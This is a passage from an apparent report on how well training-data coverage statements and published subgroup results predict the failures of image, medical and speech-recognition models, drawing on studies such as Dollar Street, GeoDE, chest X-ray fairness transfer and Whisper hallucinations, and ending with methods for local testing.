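One likely reason is that Dollar Street reaches poorer homes. *DIG In* (2023), a study of image generators, points to Dollar Street's focus on low-income, remote places and its lack of a minimum object size. GeoDE's workers needed a phone and an account with a crowdsourcing company, which probably excluded the poorest households. GeoDE's rules also excluded dark, cluttered photographs, in which objects are hard to recognise wherever the picture was taken.

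The labels also contribute to the gap. A model trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories can answer only with those categories, so Richards and colleagues had to match Dollar Street's labels to them. They paired "salt" with "salt shaker", "medication" with "medicine cabinet" and "shower" with "shower curtain". If a family keeps its salt in a bag, the photo shows no salt shaker, but the test still marks the model wrong for not answering "salt shaker". These mismatches can't explain the whole gap, because the CLIP models could use Dollar Street's own labels and still did much worse on African homes.

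The size of a regional gap therefore depends partly on the test. A developer who reported only the GeoDE result would give buyers an accurate figure, but it would be about a third as large as the equally accurate figure from Dollar Street.

### Better models and the gap between Europe and Africa

Object recognition on ImageNet improved greatly after 2012. Richards and colleagues measured how much of this progress carried over to Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world. For each point that models gained on ImageNet, they gained 0.53 points on Dollar Street, compared with an average of 1.44 points on three other tests commonly used to check whether models can handle unfamiliar images, such as sketches.

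On Dollar Street, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for European homes as for African ones. The accuracy gap between the two regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates in both regions, and a model's ImageNet score did not predict its gap.

The tripling is less bad than it sounds, because the weakest models recognised so few Dollar Street objects anywhere that they had little room for a large gap. The better models were more accurate on objects from African homes as well as European ones, so someone in Burkina Faso would still be better off with a newer model. But a buyer can't assume that a higher ImageNet score means more equal performance. *STAMP* (2026) reports a similar pattern by income, with better models improving more on objects from high-income homes.

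More data and larger models did not reduce the gap either. On average it seemed to grow with both, though the estimates were too uncertain to establish a trend. The smallest gap on GeoDE was 2.46 points, for a medium-sized version of DINOv2, a Meta model whose developers used software to select its training images. That model still had a large gap on Dollar Street.

### What DINOv2 and DINOv3 report

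Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 papers are among the few model documents that give results by both region and income. *DINOv2* (2023) reports that performance on Dollar Street was 25.7% lower for Africa than for Europe, and 31.7% lower for low-income households than for high-income ones. In *DINOv3* (2025), the corresponding differences for the newer model are just over 14% and 23%.

It's unclear how much of an improvement this is, because the *DINOv3* paper puts the older model's difference between Europe and Africa at just over 17%, not 25.7%. Both papers follow the test procedure from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022). The regional difference fell by almost half if the 25.7% figure is right, or by about a fifth if the 17% figure is. A reader can use either paper to predict the direction of the difference, but the size of even published subgroup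 differences needs checking before anyone relies on it.

A general description of the training data would have been a poor way to choose between Meta's DINOv2 and its earlier SEER models, because the model with the more diverse description was slightly less fair. Meta trained the SEER models on unfiltered images from Instagram. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), their gains over a conventional model were largest for low-income homes (23%) and for Africa (21%), as one would hope from more varied data. *DINOv2* describes a SEER model as trained on "a geographically diverse set of images" but reports that the DINOv2 model was slightly fairer across regions and incomes.

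### Texture, light and hidden objects

In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) had annotators examine about 14,000 Dollar Street images to find out what goes wrong in individual pictures. For each kind of object, the annotators saw three typical examples, pictures that a standard model had recognised with high confidence. They then chose from 16 factors, such as colour, shape and lighting, to describe how each new picture differed from the examples.

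The researchers compared how often a factor appeared among a model's mistakes with how often it appeared overall:

error ratio = (share of mistakes with the factor − share of all images with it) / share of all images with it

A ratio of zero means the factor is no more common among mistakes than elsewhere, and a ratio of 1 means it is twice as common. For one CLIP model, the ratio was 0.88 for unusual texture, 0.76 for occlusion (something blocking part of the object) and 0.73 for objects that appeared small. In low-income homes, the factors most associated with mistakes were texture, occlusion and darker lighting. Models with quite different designs had similar weaknesses.

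Two of these factors, occlusion and darkness, describe the photograph more than the object. They could cause errors even if a model's training data contained many pictures from the same country. GeoDE's rules exclude both, along with small objects, which helps explain its smaller gaps.

Texture more often reflects what people own. Annotators marked it in 10.2% of low-income images and 2.0% of high-income ones. Roofs, ceilings and floors were among the objects that differed most between rich and poor homes, while pens and phones hardly differed. Accuracy fell more for objects whose appearance varied more with income. The fall was three times as large for the quarter of objects that varied most as for the quarter that varied least. A country's share of the training images would not show that roofs vary more with income than pens do.

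Texture can't be the main explanation. The CLIP model's accuracy was 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income homes, and even if it had failed on every low-income picture with unusual texture, that would account for less than half of the gap. Gustafson and colleagues also tested a model trained to rely less on texture. It did slightly better on low-income pictures marked for texture, getting 29.3% right compared with 25.2% for the ordinary version.

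They also found that the correlation between the number of training images of an object and accuracy on it was below 0.25 for every model. This is evidence that a general shortage of sofa pictures didn't cause the failures. But the count combines sofas from everywhere, so it doesn't rule out a shortage of pictures of African sofas as the cause.

Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the labels rather than the models. The people who lived in the homes named the objects, sometimes by their use, so a pot for keeping food cool could be labelled a refrigerator. The annotators disagreed with the label on 18.1% of the images. When Gustafson and colleagues showed these images to people in several countries, they still rejected the label in nearly half of their judgements, and people from the region in the picture did so about as often as people from elsewhere. If such labels are more common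 in poor homes, as the refrigerator example suggests, they make the income gap look larger than it is.

### Region or income?

Dollar Street's regions differ greatly in wealth. The table shows the mix of incomes among each region's photographs, calculated from counts that Gustafson and colleagues published.

| | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 55% | 37% | 7% |
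| Asia | 12% | 76% | 12% |
| The Americas | 9% | 57% | 33% |
| Europe | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A comparison between Europe and Africa is therefore largely a comparison between richer and poorer homes. *DINOv3* reports that its model performed about equally well on medium- and high-income homes but 23% worse on low-income homes. If only income mattered and 55% of African homes had low incomes, performance would be about 13% lower for Africa than for Europe. The reported difference is just over 14%.

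That calculation is rough, because the shares are of photographs, while the DINOv3 test averages over homes. It also can't prove that income is the cause. More than half of the low-income photographs come from Africa, so part of the apparent effect of income could be an effect of region.

Comparing homes within one country avoids some of this confusion. DeVries and colleagues repeated their analysis on 2,221 photographs from India, and accuracy was still higher for richer homes. A coverage statement that lists images by country would have led to the same forecast for a wealthy family in Mumbai and a poor one in Bihar. Listing images by household income might have distinguished them, but web photographs rarely come with that information.

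### Do the regions rank as their training images would suggest?

GeoDE is a fairer test of region because its rules make photographs from different places more alike. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a CLIP model and a simpler model whose final layer they trained on ImageNet pictures of the same objects. "Americas" here means Central and South America, mainly Argentina, Colombia and Mexico.

| Accuracy on GeoDE | ImageNet model | CLIP |
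|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69.9% | 85.8% |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 84.0% |
| Americas | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| South-East Asia | 67.3% | 81.9% |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 79.9% |
| Africa | 62.7% | 78.7% |

Object recognition worked best in Europe, as a reader of the 2017 estimates would have predicted. But that reader would also have expected worse results in all five other regions, and the ImageNet model did almost as well in West Asia as in Europe. A list of all five would have been little help to a company deciding where to test first.

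Wealth doesn't reliably predict accuracy here either. Accuracy on pictures from East Asia, most of which came from China, Japan and South Korea, was nearly as low as on pictures from Africa. Particular objects accounted for some of the errors. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, where stoves with one or two burners are more common than in ImageNet. Accuracy on fences was over 88% in Europe and about 60% in Africa and South-East Asia.

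Newer training sets are still geographically uneven. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied three large collections of captioned images that developers use to train current models. They took captions that mention common objects such as houses and flags, used a language model to identify the country of any place named, and discarded images that didn't show the object. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supplied 48.0% of the images with English captions, while Africa supplied 3.8% and South America 1.8%.

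On GeoDE, both models did almost six points better in the Americas than in Africa, even though South America would rank below Africa by these shares. This is a loose test, because neither model was trained on these three collections and GeoDE's Americas region includes Mexico, which is not in South America. Still, the result suggests that the number of pictures from a region matters less than how closely its objects resemble those in pictures from elsewhere. The latent separation hypothesis would predict this, but Ramaswamy and colleagues did not measure how differently the models represented the same object in different regions.

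Basu and colleagues found that the number of images from a country was only moderately related to how varied those images were. The number was much more closely related to the size of the country's economy, with a correlation of 0.82. A reader without any documentation could therefore have guessed each country's share of the images fairly well from the size of its economy.

Ranking individual countries by accuracy is even harder, because the 264 homes that DeVries and colleagues used average about five per country, and one unusual home could move a country several places. They published maps of accuracy and of training images but did not report a correlation between the two. No one has tested whether countries with more training images also rank higher in accuracy.

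### Does adding photographs from a region repair its errors?

Ramaswamy and colleagues also used GeoDE for training. They replaced most of the ImageNet pictures with GeoDE pictures from all six regions, keeping the total at 38,353, and retrained the final layer.

| | ImageNet only | With GeoDE | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% | 67% |
| Americas | 68.6% | 89.1% | 65% |
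| Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% | 64% |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% | 63% |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 88.2% | 61% |
| South-East Asia | 67.3% | 86.5% | 59% |

Accuracy rose by 24 points in Africa and by 20 points in Europe, which ImageNet already covered well. The gap between them fell from 7.2 points to 3.3, though the new data removed a slightly larger share of Europe's errors than of Africa's. Most of the improvement probably came from training on pictures that workers had taken under the same rules as the test pictures, rather than from better coverage of Africa.

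Another of their experiments shows how much the style of a collection matters. A model trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures did as well on other Dollar Street pictures as one trained on 3,000 from GeoDE. On GeoDE pictures, a model trained on 4,788 from Dollar Street did worse than one trained on 250 from GeoDE. Both collections span the world, so a list of the regions they cover would not have predicted this.

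To isolate the effect of region, Ramaswamy and colleagues started again from ImageNet and added GeoDE pictures from one region at a time. Accuracy rose both in that region and in Europe, but rose more in the region that supplied the pictures. This difference is good evidence that local photographs help, beyond the benefit of matching the test's style.

Richards and colleagues also tested on a collection they had not used for training. After they retrained the last layer of an ImageNet model on Dollar Street, its gap between regions on GeoDE fell from 4.9 points to 1.6. On Dollar Street itself, the gap fell from 17.1 points to 5.5 and average accuracy rose from 23% to 77%. Much of that rise must come from learning Dollar Street's own labels, so the GeoDE result is more convincing. It shows that a fairly small set of varied pictures can reduce a gap that larger models and datasets had not.

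*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on the origin of web images. Developers often discard web images whose captions aren't in English, which removes many pictures from non-English-speaking countries. Pouget and colleagues trained models with and without this filter on the same number of examples. They translated the foreign captions into English so that the models' training data would differ in its pictures but not in its language.

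| | English captions only | All captions, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, average | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Dollar Street, gap between richest and poorest homes | 32.5 points | 27.4 points |
| GeoDE, average | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |

Accuracy improved in Africa and South America and fell in North America and Europe, so the origin of the training images affects who gets good results, as assumed in the forecast. But dropping the filter removed only about a sixth of the income gap. The rest could come from dark rooms, ambiguous labels or a lack of pictures of poor homes, whatever the language of the captions. A developer who chose the model with the better ImageNet score would also have chosen the one with the larger gap.

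Later results from the same company were less encouraging. Google DeepMind trained SigLIP 2, a model that matches images with text, on a mixture in which 10% of the examples came from non-English web pages. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that one version scored 55.2% on Dollar Street, up from 52.1% for the original SigLIP, and was better at guessing which region a photograph came from. But when they broke down the results by income and region, they found "only very minor benefits, or no benefits". The new model differed in its training methods as well as its data, so this comparison can't show what the non-English pages contributed. Still, a buyer who read about the broader data and expected smaller gaps between income groups and regions would have been disappointed.

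### Current models and products in use

Tests of the chatbots that people now use to ask about photographs have measured other skills. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to work out where pictures were taken. Scores were up to 42.7% higher in some areas than in others. *NormViz* (2026) tested 21 such models on the cultural norms of 16 countries and also found some countries consistently harder than others. Regional differences clearly persist, but neither test required a model to recognise objects such as soap or a stove, and a model that can't tell that a street is in Ghana may still correctly name the objects on it.

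Very little of the evidence on object recognition comes from products. DeVries and colleagues tested five commercial services and an internal Facebook system, whose accuracy varied across countries in a similar way to that of the commercial services. Those tests are more than seven years old and used photographs from a research collection instead of pictures submitted by customers. They don't show how often the services failed in use or whether anyone was harmed. DeVries and colleagues mention aids for blind people as one application, where mistaking soap for food would matter much more than in a photo album.

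Most of the later studies test models that other developers build into products. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, for example, turn an image into a representation, and a company can train its own final layer for its customers. In one experiment, retraining that layer on varied pictures cut the regional gap by two thirds, so a product's gap could be much smaller than the one published for its underlying model. It could also be larger if the company trained the layer only on photographs from well-lit European homes.

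## Which failures do coverage statements and reported subgroup results miss?

A published performance gap for an object recognition model may not hold for a product built on it, and a medical model's performance gaps can change when it moves to a new hospital. A developer may report truthfully that a model serves men and women equally well, yet it may serve women worse elsewhere. Other failures don't follow the groups that documentation usually lists. For example, long pauses can make a speech recogniser invent sentences, and poor lighting can stop eye-screening software from giving a result.

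### A skin model that was fair in the United States

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022), Google researchers trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions, using 12,024 cases from a service that diagnoses patients in two American states from photographs. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. On 1,924 further cases from the same service, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 percentage points. A model card based on the American test could have reported near-equal accuracy across ages, which would have misled a Colombian clinic that relied on it.

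Schrouff and colleagues found that the patients, their diseases and the photographs all differed between the American and Colombian cases. The Colombian patients were slightly older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. How common some conditions were differed even among people of the same age and sex. Among women over 65, the American cases included more eczema and psoriasis, and the Colombian cases more actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage. For one type of harmless growth in these women, a typical American case had three photographs and a typical Colombian case five, though the Colombian figure comes from only 18 cases.

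### Why equal results become unequal

A change in how common a disease is can create a performance gap by itself. Suppose a model has different strengths in younger and older patients:

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy where half of patients are ill | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy where one patient in ten is ill | 89% | 81% |

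With the same model and the same kind of images, the first hospital would report equal accuracy and the second would have a gap of eight points. The first hospital could have warned of this by publishing sensitivity and specificity for each group instead of accuracy alone.

Those two measures can change between hospitals as well. Schrouff and colleagues give a condition under which gaps in them stay the same:

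P(image | diagnosis, group, first hospital) = P(image | diagnosis, group, second hospital)

Patients from the same group with the same diagnosis must produce the same range of images at both hospitals. A different camera can break this condition, and so can a difference in severity, for instance if older patients at one hospital see a doctor only when their disease is advanced.

These changes often happen together. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new device that produces different images and is more available to some groups of patients, who may be healthier or sicker than the rest. Buying it would change the population, the frequency of disease and the images at once. Their statistical tests can detect each change, but don't measure how much each contributed to the age gap in Colombia.

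Correcting a gap in one place can widen it in another. In a second experiment, Schrouff and colleagues used records from a Boston hospital to predict which patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained the model on 80% of the 17,641 patients from the general units, then tested it on other patients from those units and on 10,442 from the cardiac units. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but the model was less accurate for people aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units.

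The researchers then adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across ages in the general units. The accuracy gap fell to 0.8 points there but rose to 11.4 points in the cardiac units. A buyer choosing by the published gap would have picked the adjusted model, which was less fair for cardiac patients. Naming the hospital in the documentation would not have helped, because all the units belonged to the same hospital.

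### Six collections of chest X-rays

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested on a much larger scale whether fairness carries over to new data. They used six public collections of chest X-rays, which differ in several ways at once.

| | Images | Patients aged 80 or over | Frontal views | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
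| MIMIC-CXR, Boston | 357,167 | 15.1% | 64.5% | 3.4% |
| CheXpert, Stanford | 222,792 | 16.0% | 85.5% | 8.7% |
| NIH, Bethesda | 112,120 | 0.9% | 100% | 4.7% |
| SIIM, Bethesda | 11,582 | 0.9% | 100% | 28.4% |
| PadChest, Alicante | 144,478 | 22.6% | 69.1% | 0.3% |
| VinDr, Hanoi | 6,354 | 5.1% | 100% | 0.7% |

They trained 3,456 models on the Boston images to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, or to recognise that an X-ray showed nothing wrong. For each disease, they measured fairness as the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the model missed. For "nothing wrong", they used the difference in the share of ill patients the model declared healthy. They compared the youngest adults with the oldest, white patients with Black patients, men with women, and white men with Black women.

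Standard models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Several methods for reducing bias closed this gap on the Boston test images with little loss of AUROC. Yang and colleagues then tested the models on the other five collections. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston reliably had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but the fairest models there were not reliably the fairest on the other collections.

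For each of 16 combinations of task and trait, they calculated the correlation between the models' gaps in Boston and their gaps on the outside images. For fluid around the lungs and age, it was 0.98, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would also have worked elsewhere. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three more were below 0.5, so the Boston results were a reasonable guide for about half of the combinations. The outside results for race come from CheXpert alone, because the other four collections don't record race.

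These correlations concern which model is fairest, not how large its gap will be. Yang and colleagues also broke down the change in size for individual models:

new gap = old gap + rise in error for women − rise in error for men

One model was trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with nothing wrong. The shares of ill women and ill men it declared healthy there differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the share rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

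Recent reviews don't establish how common such changes are. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity at new sites, but this figure is for patients overall. In *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, Alluhaibi (2026) reviewed 87 publications and found five studies that defined their subgroup gaps clearly enough to compare, but the definitions were incompatible, so Alluhaibi couldn't combine the results. Only 7 of the 87 described monitoring fairness after a system was deployed.

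### Whisper's invented sentences

Traits other than accent also cause trouble for speech recognition. People with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, often pause for a long time when they speak. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings of 437 people with and without aphasia through OpenAI's Whisper service twice in April and May 2023. They then looked for text that differed between the two runs and checked it by hand.

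Whisper invented text in 187 of the recordings (1.4%). The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, a statistically significant difference. About 38% of the transcripts with invented text included something harmful, such as violence, a false name or an imaginary illness. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper's transcript included an invented claim that he had killed a number of people. The true rates are probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was identical in both runs.

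Subgroup results that use word error rate can miss invented content, because a transcript with an invented killing may have the same error rate as one with a few misheard words.

Pauses seem to be part of the cause. On average, 41% of a recording contained no voice when the speaker had aphasia, compared with 15% for other speakers. In the researchers' statistical model, that difference would raise the odds of invented text by about 28%. But speakers with aphasia also said fewer words per recording, which would lower the odds by about 20%, so pauses alone don't explain the higher rate.

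Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts from October 2023 in a follow-up, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*. They confirmed 56 cases of invented text from Whisper, 53 of them for speakers with aphasia, but found none from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Rev AI on the same speech. Pauses therefore don't make every recogniser invent text, so something about Whisper itself must contribute. They also cite reporting that Nabla, a medical transcription tool built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million doctor visits. That figure doesn't show how many of the notes contained invented text.

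### Did later versions stop inventing text?

Whisper had improved by December 2023, when Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through it again. It invented text in only 12 of them, nine from speakers with aphasia. Chance variation between runs does not explain the drop, since 125 of the recordings had produced invented text in both earlier runs. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which describes a modified version of the model, reports no harmful invented text on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, although the model got stuck repeating text on 10 of them.

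The downloadable versions of Whisper still produce text when nobody is speaking. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested three of them on 42 clips of quiet background noise. Large-v2 produced text for 85.7% of the clips, large-v3 for 61.9% and the faster turbo version for 59.5%. These rates are far higher than 1.4% because the clips contained no speech.

Further training can reduce the problem, but it may also make a model miss real speech. One model that other developers had trained with non-speech audio produced text for only 16.7% of the quiet clips, but it recovered 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by adding recordings of people saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best resulting model produced text for 2.4% of the quiet clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases.

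OpenAI reports that a newer transcription model invented text about 90% less often than Whisper v2 in an internal test with noise and silence. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API* dates that model to December 2025. OpenAI plans to shut down its Whisper service in February 2027, according to OpenAI's *Speech to text*, but this won't affect copies that people run themselves. Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million downloads of Whisper large-v3 a month.

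### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

The records from Thailand come from clinics that used Google's AI system to examine photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. They found that the system's standards for image quality conflicted with the conditions the nurses worked in.

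The nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light. The system, which had learned from high-resolution images, rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. The clinics told patients with rejected photographs to return or see a specialist on another day, which was difficult for people who couldn't take time off work. Slow internet connections added to the delays, since each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload.

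A coverage statement listing the patients' ages and countries would not have predicted these failures. Accuracy figures calculated only from usable photographs can also miss them. Suppose a system detects 90% of cases in usable photographs but rejects 20% of photographs, at the same rate for patients with and without the disease. It then detects only 72% of all cases at the first appointment, and patients whose photographs were rejected get a diagnosis only if they go to another appointment.

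A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), found that the system was accurate at nine primary care sites in Thailand. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, and its specificity was about the same as theirs. Google says the model has now supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

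### How good averages hide a failing group

A subgroup result is itself an average, and it can hide a smaller group that the model serves badly. The smaller group may be a combination of traits that the documentation reports only separately. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 sick patients, half of them women and half of them over 65:

| | Sick patients | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
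| Younger men | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Older men | 450 | 405 | 90% |
| Younger women | 450 | 405 | 90% |
| Older women | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All men | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| All women | 500 | 430 | 86% |
| All younger patients | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| All older patients | 500 | 430 | 86% |

A model card that reported results separately by sex and by age would show equal numbers of men and women, equal numbers of older and younger patients, and sensitivities of 86% to 90%. It would not show that the classifier misses half of the cases in older women, who make up only 5% of the test set. At a clinic where half of the sick patients are older women, overall sensitivity would fall from 88% to 70%, even if sensitivity stayed the same within each combination of sex and age. A hidden subgroup can therefore also explain why results change between sites.

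Alluhaibi notes in a review that some gaps in chest X-ray models are larger for people with certain combinations of traits, such as Black women. Developers can report results for combinations, as Mitchell and colleagues recommended for model cards, but the groups soon become small. Five traits with two values each give 32 combinations. A test set of 1,000 sick patients would have an average of about 31 per group, and a sensitivity of 90% measured on 31 patients would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

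A single figure for aphasia can hide differences, as a single "African" accent label can. Mei and colleagues grouped speakers with aphasia by clinical type and averaged the word error rates of the six speech recognition services they tested.

| | Speakers | Average word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anomic aphasia (mild, fluent) | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction aphasia | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 19 | 17.8% |
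| Broca's aphasia | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global aphasia (most severe) | 12 | 30.5% |

The services had an average error rate of about 7% for speakers without aphasia. They were almost as accurate for people with anomic aphasia, but far less accurate for people with global aphasia. Which service was best also depended on the type of aphasia. Whisper ranked third of the six for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia, though the global aphasia result is based on 12 people. A clinic that chose a service by its average for all speakers with aphasia could have picked one that works poorly for its most severely affected patients. Mei and colleagues could make this comparison only because clinicians had recorded each speaker's diagnosis.

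### Would fuller documentation catch these failures?

A defender of coverage statements could reply that makers should document more than the people represented in the data. Bender and Friedman's format already covers the speech situation and recording quality, and a similar statement for medical images could describe cameras, lighting and types of clinic. Listing the diagnoses in the training data would also help, since skin classifiers often fail on diseases missing from it.

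Detailed documentation is fairly useful for predicting failures related to equipment and image quality. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, a 2026 review, describes an MRI model that performed worse on scanners from manufacturers other than GE. A hospital with another brand could have seen the risk if the documentation had named the training scanners. Knowing the clinical setting also helps. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that at Temple University in Philadelphia, eye photographs from nine primary care settings were three times more likely to be unusable than those from two eye clinics.

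In Thailand, a statement that the system was trained on high-resolution images could have led someone to check the clinics' lighting. It would not have shown that the system would reject a fifth of the photographs, and no description of the training data would have revealed the slow internet connections.

For Whisper, the most useful entry in a coverage statement would probably be the amount of audio without speech, not the number of speakers with aphasia. Zolkepli argues that speech datasets contain too few examples in which the correct transcript is blank, because their makers usually cut recordings to the parts where someone is talking. The same cutting makes the resulting errors hard to find in tests. Zolkepli searched for invented or endlessly repeated text in two collections that both draw on YouTube, and found it in 54.7% of clips from the uncut collection and 0.41% of clips from the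 one cut to speech. A developer could therefore document its test set accurately and still report almost none of the invented text that users would encounter.

Fuller documentation would help less with results that change between hospitals. If the American skin dataset's documentation had included the patients' ages, their conditions and the number of photographs per case, a Colombian clinic could have compared those figures with its own and seen the differences. But it could not have predicted from them that the age gap would grow to nearly 13 points. In the Boston hospital's case, a reader would have known that cardiac units differ from general ones, but would have had no reason to expect the correction for age to backfire.

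Longer documents also give readers more differences to worry about. Yang and colleagues compared disease frequencies and image characteristics across their X-ray collections and found statistically significant differences in every comparison. A hospital that treated any such difference as a warning would have rejected every model from elsewhere, including those that stayed fair.

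## What predicts failure better than a coverage statement?

A hospital that compares its own patients with a description of the patients in a model's training data will always find differences, and it can't tell from the description which ones matter. It can learn much more by running the model on some of its own cases with confirmed answers. When there are no confirmed answers, other methods can estimate how well the model is doing, but most of them don't predict which people it will fail.

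| Method | What it needs | What it can forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Local test | Cases from the place of use, with correct answers | Accuracy for each subgroup with enough cases |
| Model confidence, or agreement between models | Cases from the place of use, without answers | Overall accuracy, if the new data differ in a suitable way |
| STAMP | Images from the original source only | Which of several models will do best elsewhere |
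| Distance between datasets | Training data and new data, without answers | That the data differ, and sometimes how much accuracy will fall |
| Concept counts | The training data | Which objects a model will recognise badly |

### A small test at the place of use

To test a skin classifier, a hospital could take every tenth patient referred over several months and have its usual staff photograph them with the usual equipment. Photographs that the software rejects should stay in the sample, because those patients need a diagnosis too. Doctors then diagnose each patient without seeing the classifier's output. They should use biopsies where they can, since dermatologists judging photographs by eye also miss cancers on dark skin. The hospital then calculates sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup.

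The results of a local test reflect the combined effect of the local patients, diseases, cameras and staff, including differences that nobody thought to document. A Colombian clinic could have used one to find the 13-point age gap in Google's skin model without knowing what caused it. The Thai nurses would have seen within days that the software was rejecting a fifth of their photographs.

The test has to be large enough. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests, each on 100 patients, of a model that predicts whether patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. The model's predictions were accurate by design. Yet among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated true risk ranged from about 0% to 30%, depending on which patients were sampled. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people with the condition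 and 100 without. Riley and colleagues treat this only as a starting point and recommend calculating the required sample size for each model and setting.

Small subgroups make this much harder. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives a kidney disease example in which a random sample of 511 patients would include about 370 White, 40 Black and 13 Asian people. The example concerns building a model, but the arithmetic is the same for testing one. With 13 patients, one extra mistake lowers accuracy by almost eight percentage points. If a group makes up 2% of patients and one in ten of them has the disease, a random sample would need about 50,000 patients to include 100 cases from that group.

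A hospital can reduce that number by deliberately sampling more people from small groups. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) explains that the uncertainty in a gap depends mainly on the number of labelled cases in the smaller group. In its example, the smaller group makes up 20% of the data, a fifth of each group has the condition, and sensitivity is 95% in one group and 90% in the other. If the smaller group is the one with 90%, measuring the gap to within five points either way would take a random sample of about 3,900 people, but only about 2,100 if half came from each group. To get an overall figure, the hospital would then have to weight the smaller group as a fifth of patients instead of half.

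Even a well-designed test can miss rare failures. Whisper's transcripts contained harmful made-up text for roughly one in 200 of the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues studied, so a clinic that tested it on 200 similar recordings would have about a one in three chance of seeing none. For some groups, the cases needed for a test barely exist. Establishing DERM's sensitivity on dark skin, for example, would require dozens of cancers on dark skin.

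Many hospitals already test at least some of their models. The US government's health technology office, ASTP (2025), reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most had evaluated models for accuracy and bias, but fewer had evaluated all or most of their models. In a separate study described by the University of Minnesota, 61% of hospitals had evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with less money and expertise, which are the ones that tend to buy models off the shelf, were less likely to have done these evaluations.

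### Getting more from a few labels

Diagnoses are expensive, but hospitals have plenty of undiagnosed images. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) use both in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*. They run several classifiers on every case and compare the patterns of scores. If sick patients tend to get one pattern and healthy patients another, a few known diagnoses are enough to show which is which. They then estimate how likely each remaining patient is to be sick and use those probabilities to estimate each classifier's accuracy.

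With 20 to 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the method's error was about a fifth of the error from using the labelled cases alone. Shanmugam and colleagues also tried it on subgroups. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, so a hospital still has to label some of its own cases.

Such shortcuts can also give false confidence. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) warns that an earlier method could give very precise but wrong estimates for subgroups when its statistical assumptions failed. A hospital with 13 labelled Asian patients can at least tell from the small sample that its estimate is rough.

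### Estimating accuracy with no labels

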